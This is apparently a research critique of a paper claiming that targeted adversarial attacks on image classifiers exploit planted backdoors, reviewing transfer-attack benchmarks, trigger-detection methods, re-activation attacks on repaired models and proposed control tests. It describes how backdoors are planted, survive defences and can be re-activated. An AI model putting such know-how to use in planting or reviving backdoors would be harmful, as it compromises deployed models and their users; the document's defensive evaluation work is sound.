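They compared three losses under a norm bound of 16/255. The first was cross-entropy, and the second raised the target logit. The third, Po+Trip, strengthens the gradient as the attack goes on and also pushes the image away from its original class. They made the adversarial images using several networks at once and tested them on another network with a similar architecture. The table shows the average percentage of images that got the target label.

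| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6 | 87.7 |
| Po+Trip | 56.8 | 84.4 |
| Target logit | 57.8 | 88.1 |

The elaborate loss was five points better than cross-entropy after 20 steps but three points worse after 100. More steps didn't always reverse the order. When Zhao and colleagues made images using only a ResNet-50 and tested them on a DenseNet-121, Po+Trip still led cross-entropy after 300 steps, by 54.7% to 42.6%. The plain logit loss beat both with 72.5%.

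The choice of target can also change the ranking. Cross-entropy did best when the target was the model's second choice for the image, with 89.9% against 83.8% for the logit loss. When the target was the least likely class, cross-entropy reached 25.1% and the logit loss 52.8%. Abad and colleagues use one target class throughout, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the ranking of T-PGD and FGA depends on the target.

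*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found similar problems when it retested 23 transfer attacks, mostly untargeted. Some of these attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image, and newer methods had often been tested with more copies than the older ones they were reported to beat. In one comparison, a newer attack with 20 copies fooled the test network on 68.6% of images, against 65.4% for an older attack with one copy. With 20 copies, the older attack reached 76.5%. The paper recommends plotting success against the number of steps to show whether an attack has converged and whether extra steps have started to lower its success rate.

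In their 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps. On average across the twelve models and defences other than the source network, the logit loss reached the target on 11% of images and Po+Trip on 4%. A method that mixes the attacked image's features with those of clean images reached 32%, but another that fine-tunes the attacked image in feature space reached only 6%. Only one of the two feature methods therefore beat the logit loss, although Wang and colleagues conclude that manipulating intermediate features consistently beats manipulating logits.

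Running T-PGD for too few steps can't explain why FGA succeeds less often, because more steps should, if anything, raise T-PGD's success rate. But it could affect the comparison of how closely each attack follows d, which is Abad and colleagues' main evidence for FGA.

### Alignment with the backdoor direction

Abad and colleagues accept that a plain attack can reach y_t without using the backdoor, but say FGA ensures that the attack uses it. In support, they plot alignment with d against success rate for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and several values of β. FGA aligned more closely with d than T-PGD in every setting, and the gap was largest at β = 10, the highest value they tried. Larger budgets also increased the effect. The plots cover ResNet-18 and VGG-19 with BadNets, Blend and WaNet, but leave out Input-Aware, the backdoor that resisted the attacks most.

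Most of this follows from the inequality above. A perfect guided search always ends with features at least as far along d as a plain search does, and raising β never reduces that distance. This is true for any model and any direction, including a random direction in a model with no backdoor. The result confirms that the extra term works as designed, but it isn't evidence that d is related to a backdoor.

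A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the network has two features, the target's row of the last layer, w_t, has length 1, and the rows for the other classes are zero. While the target's probability is close to zero, the plain attack tries to move the features along w_t, and the guided attack tries to move them along w_t + βd. If the pixels allowed the features to move freely, the first step would have these cosines with d:

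| Direction d | Plain attack | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of 0.6 with w_t | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.997 |
| At right angles to w_t | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.995 |

In the second row, d has no effect on the target logit, but the guided attack still aligns with d much better than the plain attack does, and the gap grows with β. Real features can't move this freely, but Sabour and colleagues showed that an attack can move them far even in an untrained network.

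The first row shows why the plain attack also aligns with d. Raising the target logit tends to move the features along w_t, and d is likely to point partly the same way because the trigger also produces the target label. In this example, raising the target logit is enough to give the plain attack a cosine of 0.6 with d. Any other direction that favours y_t could give a similar cosine.

Measurements at other layers suggest that this matters in practice. In the transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues attacked, alignment with the BadNets direction rose only near the output, and they attribute the rise mostly to the label. Abad and colleagues measure alignment only in the last features before the logits, where the label has the most influence.

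If the alignment plots use the settings in the appendix, FGA also ran for more steps than T-PGD, 200 compared with 20. A longer T-PGD run would keep raising the target logit after the label had changed, which could move the features further along d. Running FGA with β = 0 for 200 steps would remove the difference in steps.

Even a high alignment doesn't establish that the backdoor caused the misclassification. Suppose the target's lead must rise by 4 to change an image's label, and a guided perturbation adds 5 through ordinary features and 3 through movement along d. The movement along d is substantial, but the label would have changed without it. This can happen because FGA rewards the attack both for reaching the label and for moving along d, and the attack can reach the label through ordinary features while also moving along d.

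Abad and colleagues also describe the alignment of T-PGD and FGA as similar, which is compatible with FGA always being higher if the gap is small. But if the plain attack follows d almost as closely as FGA does, guidance is hardly needed to reach the backdoor. If the gap is large, T-PGD may be using other weaknesses, which would justify FGA but undermine the claim that plain attacks naturally find the backdoor. The size of the gap therefore matters more than its sign, and it would be more informative alongside the same measurement on a clean model.

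### What counts as the backdoor region

From the similar success rates and alignment, Abad and colleagues infer that the "backdoor region" is large enough for different searches to end up in it. The strength of this evidence depends on how they define the region, and one of their definitions includes every feature vector that the model classifies as y_t. Under that definition, every successful targeted attack ends up in the region, and so does an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane (class 0 in CIFAR-10) if the model labels it correctly. A clean model would also have a backdoor region under that definition.

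Their geometric description suggests a narrower definition of the backdoor region. They picture the clean images from other classes as a cloud in feature space that is thin in the direction d, and the trigger shifts this cloud along d. If the backdoor region were only the area around the shifted cloud, an attack could reach y_t without entering it, and one could check whether T-PGD does enter it. Alignment with d would be only part of that check, because an attacked image could move the right distance along d but so much in other directions that it ended up far from the triggered images.

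The definition also affects the theory. Abad and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove alternative triggers exist and are an inevitable consequence of backdoor training. Under the broad definition, any adversarial image labelled y_t could count as an alternative trigger, so the existence of these triggers would not be specific to backdoors.

The argument based on d makes alternative triggers plausible, because if the trigger moves the features a meaningful distance along d, other pixel patterns that cause a similar shift should also favour y_t. It doesn't guarantee that such a pattern lies within a given budget of a given image. At 8/255, T-PGD failed to reach y_t on 93% of CIFAR-100 images for Input-Aware. A better search might succeed on more images, but the theory doesn't set a minimum success rate.

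### Attacks on repaired models

The results on repaired models matter most to defenders. Abad and colleagues applied two defences to their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models. The first, BAN, fine-tunes the model while adding adversarial noise to its neurons, on the theory that noise makes backdoor neurons push predictions toward the target label. The second, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), fine-tunes the model to match the internal attention maps of a clean teacher network. The table shows the percentage of images classified as y_t after each defence.

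| Backdoor | Trigger after BAN | FGA after BAN | Trigger after NAD | FGA after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Blend | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-Aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

Both defences reduced the original triggers' success rates to about chance, except that Input-Aware's rate was still 21% after BAN. FGA still reached y_t on 74% to 87% of images after BAN and on 63% to 85% after NAD. Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences removed the triggers but left the backdoors in place.

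The figures are also compatible with complete removal of the backdoor. Undefended image classifiers are vulnerable to targeted attacks even if they never had a backdoor, so a successfully repaired model could easily give rates this high. Abad and colleagues don't report results for T-PGD on the repaired models or for FGA on clean ones, although they had to train a clean model as the teacher for NAD.

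The budget is uncertain as well, because Abad and colleagues don't state whether these tests used 32/255 or the appendix's default of 8/255. For Input-Aware, the direction of the effect depends on which they used. If it was 32/255, FGA's success fell from 92% before the repair to 74% or 85%. If it was 8/255, even the plain attack had reached only 22% before the repair, so the defences may have made the label much easier to reach.

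For the other three backdoors, the rates after repair are lower than either attack's rates before repair. The defences may have stopped the attacks from exploiting the backdoor. Or fine-tuning may have made the model harder to attack in general, which is plausible for BAN because it trains with adversarial noise.

Abad and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by training on FGA images relabelled with their correct classes. After this training, FGA images at 8/255 still worked 97.70% of the time on the CIFAR-10 BadNets model, and a new FGA search reached 97.24%. They explain that suppressing one alternative trigger leaves the rest of the backdoor subspace available. But even without a backdoor, training on one kind of adversarial image often fails to stop another search. For example, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images had 0% accuracy against PGD.

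Abad and colleagues say this procedure also largely failed to remove the original trigger, but the column they cite gives results for the FGA images, so it doesn't show whether the original trigger still worked. Mu and colleagues tested the original BadNets trigger in a similar experiment on Tiny ImageNet and found that it almost stopped working.

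## What evidence would show that an attack used the backdoor?

An attack can reach y_t, and even align with the backdoor direction d, without using the backdoor. Evidence that it used the backdoor must be a result that ordinary weaknesses wouldn't also produce. The weakest useful test is to compare y_t with other labels. Stronger tests are to repeat the attack on a clean model, compare d with other directions, and finally remove d from the model.

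### Is the backdoor's label easier to reach than the others?

The simplest test is to run T-PGD toward every label with the same settings. If y_t is no easier to reach than the other labels, the success rate gives no reason to suspect a backdoor. The perturbation budget has to be small, because with a large one the attack may reach every label almost every time.

Most researchers who compare labels look for one change that works on all images, which is closer to what a trigger does. The best-known method dates from 2019, when Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, searched for a mask m and a pattern Δ that turn an image x into

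x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

The mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. For each label, the search looks for the smallest mask that makes the model assign that label to images from all the other classes. An outlier test then checks whether one label needs a much smaller mask than the rest.

The trigger is itself a solution, so if a white 3 × 3 square sends every image to y_t, the smallest mask for y_t can't cover more than nine pixels. The other labels have no such limit and usually need larger masks. The test assumes that most labels have no backdoor, since a label can only stand out against normal ones. Wang and colleagues also considered checking whether the model's mistakes favour one label, but this consistently failed on their backdoored traffic-sign model.

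In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) first build a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools the model on most images. They begin with no change and go through a few hundred clean images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to send an image to the chosen label, they add the smallest further change that does. They then refine the result to cover as little of the image as possible. For one ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, the total size of the final perturbation (the sum of its absolute values) was 4.49 for the backdoor's label and averaged 53.76 for the other nine.

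The main tests covered 240 models trained on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and an appendix covers more datasets. The table shows how many models each method flagged as backdoored in some of these tests.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | Universal Soldier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, clean | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, patch trigger | 93 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, Input-Aware trigger | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
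| German traffic signs, clean | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| German traffic signs, patch trigger | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

Neural Cleanse missed every Input-Aware backdoor, so a model can have a backdoor even when the method finds no outliers. Xu and colleagues explain that the method's search mostly adjusts the mask and barely changes the random starting pattern, which may look nothing like the trigger.

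The false alarms matter more here. A fifth of the clean traffic-sign models had a label that was unusually easy to reach, although nobody had planted a backdoor. Xu and colleagues suggest that some classes have natural features strong enough to work in a perturbation as small as a trigger. An attack toward such a label could appear to use a backdoor in a model that has none.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, by Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), applies the comparison to the features just before the last layer. For each label k, it finds the shortest shift s that would give every clean image that label:

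minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (φ(x_i) + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other label j

Here w_j is again the row of the last layer's weights for class j. This problem is convex, so a solver can find the true minimum, whereas a search over pixels can get stuck. Iwahana and colleagues then calculate how many standard deviations the length of each label's shift is above or below the average.

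| | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, lowest label | −1.48 | −1.52 | −2.45 |
| Six backdoored models, backdoor's label | −2.35 to −2.92 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −4.18 to −6.85 |
| Threshold for a backdoor | −2.0 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

The backdoor's label had the lowest value in all 18 backdoored models, but the CIFAR-10 threshold would also have flagged the clean Tiny ImageNet model as backdoored. This is partly because Tiny ImageNet has 200 labels and CIFAR-10 has ten, and the lowest of more values tends to be lower by chance. The lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve averages about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 averages about 2.7 below. Deciding whether a value is unusually low therefore requires a clean model for comparison, or at least a correction for the number of labels.

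One way to rule out a naturally easy label is to retrain the model with a different backdoor target and see whether the advantage moves to the new target. Iwahana and colleagues tried different targets on CIFAR-10, and the shift was generally shortest for whichever class they had poisoned.

Even then, the result shows only that the model has a short route to y_t, and T-PGD may not have taken it. How size is measured also matters. A patch is small if one counts pixels, but in the earlier two-path example only 5% of the l-infinity attack's gain came through the patch.

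### Does the same attack do as well on a clean model?

Attacking a clean model shows how well the attack would have worked without the backdoor. The clean model should have the same architecture and training as the backdoored model, except for the poisoned images. The attack should use the same target label, loss, budget, step size, number of steps and starting points on both models.

Abad and colleagues could have compared T-PGD and FGA on clean and backdoored models. Their clean CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 was 79.04% accurate, close to the 78.90% of the one with a BadNets backdoor. But they tested the clean models only by stamping the triggers on images, and they concluded that clean models have "no inherent backdoor region" because the triggers failed. That test doesn't measure how often T-PGD or FGA would reach class 0 on a clean model.

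*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) did include this control. The paper studies backdoored models that a defence has repaired, so that the trigger no longer works. The attack looks for one small perturbation, of at most 0.05 (about 13/255), that makes the model assign the backdoor's label to many triggered images. The table shows the attack's success rate. For the repaired models, the rate is averaged over several backdoors and defences.

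| Network and dataset | Clean models | Repaired models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 8.92 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 31.28 |
| ResNet-18, German traffic signs | 53.33 | 67.14 | 13.81 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 16.35 |

The evidence that a backdoor survived repair is the difference between the attack's success rate on repaired models and its rate on clean models, which never had a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on repaired models and 85% on clean ones, a difference of only 9 percentage points. The difference is much larger on Tiny ImageNet. FGA's success rates of 63% to 87% on repaired models need the same comparison. Its rate on clean models could well be high too, because FGA can fit its perturbation to each image separately, which is an easier task.

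The defence itself may have contributed to the difference, so a better control would be to apply the same defence to a clean model before attacking it.

Success rates near 100% also leave little room for a difference between models. If T-PGD reached y_t on 98% of images on a clean model, a backdoor could add at most two percentage points, however much the attack relied on it. Researchers could compare the models at several smaller budgets, or measure the smallest budget that works for each image. But similar results on both models wouldn't completely rule out that the attack used the backdoor, since the attack in the two-path example succeeded whether or not it relied on the trigger.

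Zhu and colleagues also propose a measure that looks inside the network, the backdoor existence coefficient. It asks how much of the backdoor's internal activity remains after a defence, and has a clean model built into its scale. The calculation has three steps:

1. In the backdoored model, find the neurons in each layer whose activations change most when the trigger appears.
2. Run triggered images through the backdoored, repaired and clean models, and record the activations of the neurons in those positions. Compare the repaired and clean models with the backdoored one using centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when two models treat the same images as similar to each other.
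3. Rescale the similarity in each layer so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, then average over the layers.

If S_repaired and S_clean are the two models' similarities to the backdoored one, a layer's score is

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

since the backdoored model's similarity to itself is 1. Suppose the repaired model's similarity is 0.85. If the clean model's is 0.40, the score is 0.75, and most of the backdoor's distinctive activity remains. If the clean model's is 0.80, the score is only 0.25, because a network with no backdoor behaves almost the same way.

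Zhu and colleagues found high coefficients in many repaired models in which the trigger rarely worked. Defences with a training objective similar to adversarial training produced the lowest coefficients. Models with higher coefficients were usually easier to attack again.

But a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights. If the clean model started from different weights, the neuron in a given position may have a different function in that model. The repaired model would then look more like the backdoored one even if the backdoor were gone. Repeating the calculation with neurons that barely respond to the trigger would show how much of the coefficient comes from the shared starting weights. The coefficient also describes a whole model, so a high value means the backdoor's internal activity is still there but doesn't show that a particular perturbation produces it.

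### Does the attack follow the backdoor direction more than other directions?

We can use alignment to test individual attacked images, but a cosine with d means little without a comparison. Random directions are an obvious but weak comparison, because almost any systematic effect would produce a larger cosine. In the transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues studied, each token has 768 activations, so the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one typically lies within about 0.04 of zero.

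Their results for Blend on CIFAR-100 show the problem. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the change that untargeted PGD caused at layer 1 had an average cosine of 0.51 with the backdoor direction for the 3,193 images that did not get the label y_t, which is far above the random level. The average was 0.35 for the seven images that did get that label.

Another of their experiments helps explain this. They added the backdoor direction to the classification token of clean images, one layer at a time. Adding it in the early layers generally didn't produce y_t, but the success rate then rose sharply over two or three layers, around layers 5 and 6 for SSBA. Before those layers, the direction reflects how the trigger changes the token but doesn't yet control the label.

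This token is therefore most informative in the layers after the direction starts to control the label and before the label dominates the activations. For Blend and patch triggers, adding a direction to all tokens worked from the earliest layers, so a test on those models should also cover the image-patch tokens.

A harder comparison uses c, the direction in the same layer from the average clean image to the average real photograph of the target class y_t. An attack that makes an image resemble that class should move it along c, even on a model with no backdoor. If d and c overlap, the attack will also appear to follow d.

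Suppose the cosine between d and c is 0.6. An attack that moves exactly along c has a cosine of 0.6 with d, although it makes no use of anything specific to the trigger. To correct for this, subtract the shared part and rescale what is left to length one:

d′ = (d − 0.6c) / 0.8

The attack along c now has a cosine of 0 with d′, while an attack exactly along d has a cosine of 0.8. Researchers could make the same measurement for T-PGD attacks aimed at other labels. They could also make it on a clean model, where stamping the trigger also shifts the activations a little, which gives a direction to compare.

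Karayalçin and colleagues compared images that reached y_t with images that got other labels. This comparison controls for the general effect of PGD but not for the effect of the label. They mention that attack directions toward other classes may be worth studying. Neither they nor Abad and colleagues report cosines with random directions or with other classes' directions.

The shift s that Iwahana and colleagues calculate might seem a convenient substitute for d, since it doesn't require the trigger. They found that it closely resembles the average change the trigger causes. But their solution has the form

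s = Σ_j λ_j(w_k − w_j), with every λ_j at least zero

For k = t, the plain attack pushes the features along Σ_j p_j(w_t − w_j), which has the same form as s but different weights. T-PGD would therefore tend to align with s on any model, even one without a backdoor. So s could help identify a backdoor's label, but it would be a poor test of whether an attack used the backdoor.

### Does the attack still work without the backdoor direction?

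The strongest tests change the network's internal activity and check whether the attack still succeeds. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) include such a test in *UNICORN*, their method for reconstructing unknown triggers. They point out that a search for a trigger can return a general image change that isn't specific to the planted backdoor.

Their method therefore looks for a small part of a layer, by default 10%, that carries the trigger's effect. It copies the activations in that part from an image with the candidate trigger into the activations of a different, clean image. If the candidate works through the backdoor, the copied activations should produce y_t whatever the rest of the clean image contains.

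One could apply the same test to images attacked with T-PGD. The test would still need a clean model for comparison, because strong ordinary features of the target class might also override the other image.

Karayalçin and colleagues remove the backdoor direction from the weights instead. Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. For every weight matrix W that writes to this vector, they calculate

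W_new = W − rrᵀW

where r is the backdoor direction from one chosen layer. If W would have produced the output v, W_new produces v − (r · v)r, which has no component along r. For example, with r = (1, 0), an output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The formula needs r to have length one. With r = (2, 0), the same output would become (−9, 2), which reverses the component and enlarges it.

They did this on 33 models whose triggers originally worked at least 90% of the time. On average, the trigger's success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Blend on CIFAR-100 was the exception. So in most of these models, the trigger depends on a single direction. Adding that direction to every token of a clean image, without changing any weights, produced y_t 93.7% of the time.

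Removal can also reduce accuracy on the target class. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100 models with 5% of the training data poisoned, including two left out of the average above because their triggers worked too rarely. The last two columns give the percentage of real photographs of class y_t that the model classified correctly.

| Backdoor | Trigger before | Trigger after | Target class before | Target class after |
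|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7 | 0.0 | 91 | 70 |
| Blend | 99.5 | 53.9 | 92 | 81 |
| WaNet | 75.8 | 0.0 | 75 | 14 |
| SSBA | 98.0 | 0.1 | 89 | 74 |
| BPP | 98.2 | 0.0 | 73 | 38 |
| TrojanNN | 99.7 | 0.0 | 90 | 0 |

After backdoor removal, the TrojanNN model never recognised the target class, y_t. This barely affects overall accuracy, because each class makes up only 1% of the test images. If T-PGD failed to reach y_t on that model, that might be because the model can hardly output y_t at all.

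The WaNet and BPP models also lost much of their ability to recognise the target class, and untargeted PGD aligned most closely with their backdoors in the middle layers. The backdoor direction in these models may overlap with features the network uses to recognise real members of the class. Some of the alignment could then come from those ordinary features, which is another reason to compare d with the target-class direction.

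A good model for this test would still recognize the target class after the backdoor is removed. The Tiny ImageNet model with SSBA and 10% poisoning comes close. Removal cut its trigger's success rate from 99.3% to 0.1%, while recognition of the target class fell only from 94% to 90%. Untargeted PGD also followed the backdoor direction closely on this model.

A researcher could attack the original model, remove the trigger-related direction r, and give the same attacked images to the edited model. If the images lose the target label y_t, the perturbations probably depended on r. Other edits to the model might also make the images lose that label, so the researcher should also remove a comparable direction unrelated to the trigger and check that the images keep it.

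Running a new attack on the edited model shows whether an attack can succeed without the backdoor. T-PGD might do so even if it originally used the backdoor, because the new search can adapt to the edit. A fair baseline is the success rate on a clean model with a comparable direction removed.

Nobody seems to have published either version for a targeted attack. Karayalçin and colleagues ran PGD only on the unedited models, and they report the trigger's success after removal but no new attack. Abad and colleagues reran FGA on altered models, but the defences they used fine-tune the network rather than removing a specific direction.

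ResNet-18 has no single residual stream of fixed size, so this weight edit doesn't carry over directly. A researcher could instead subtract the attack's movement along d at one layer and run the rest of the network:

φ(x′) − [(φ(x′) − φ(x)) · d] d

In the earlier example, where the target's lead had to rise by 4 and ordinary features alone added 5, the label would stay the same. If they had added only 3, the label would change back. An earlier layer would again be better than the last one.

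The table gives the result to expect from each test, assuming the clean and random-direction controls described above.

| Test | If the attack used the backdoor | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Attack every label in turn | y_t needs an unusually small budget, and the advantage moves when the backdoor has a different target | y_t is no easier than other labels, or is just as easy on a clean model |
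| Run the same attack on a clean model | The attack succeeds less often there at small budgets | The success rates are similar at every budget |
| Measure alignment in the middle layers | The attack follows d more closely than random directions, even after subtracting the overlap with the target class | The overlap explains the alignment, or alignment appears only near the output |
| Remove the direction and reuse the attacked images | Most images lose the label y_t, while the model still recognises real photographs of that class | Most images keep the label y_t |
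| Remove the direction and run a new attack | Success falls toward the clean model's rate, unless that rate was already as high | Success hardly changes |
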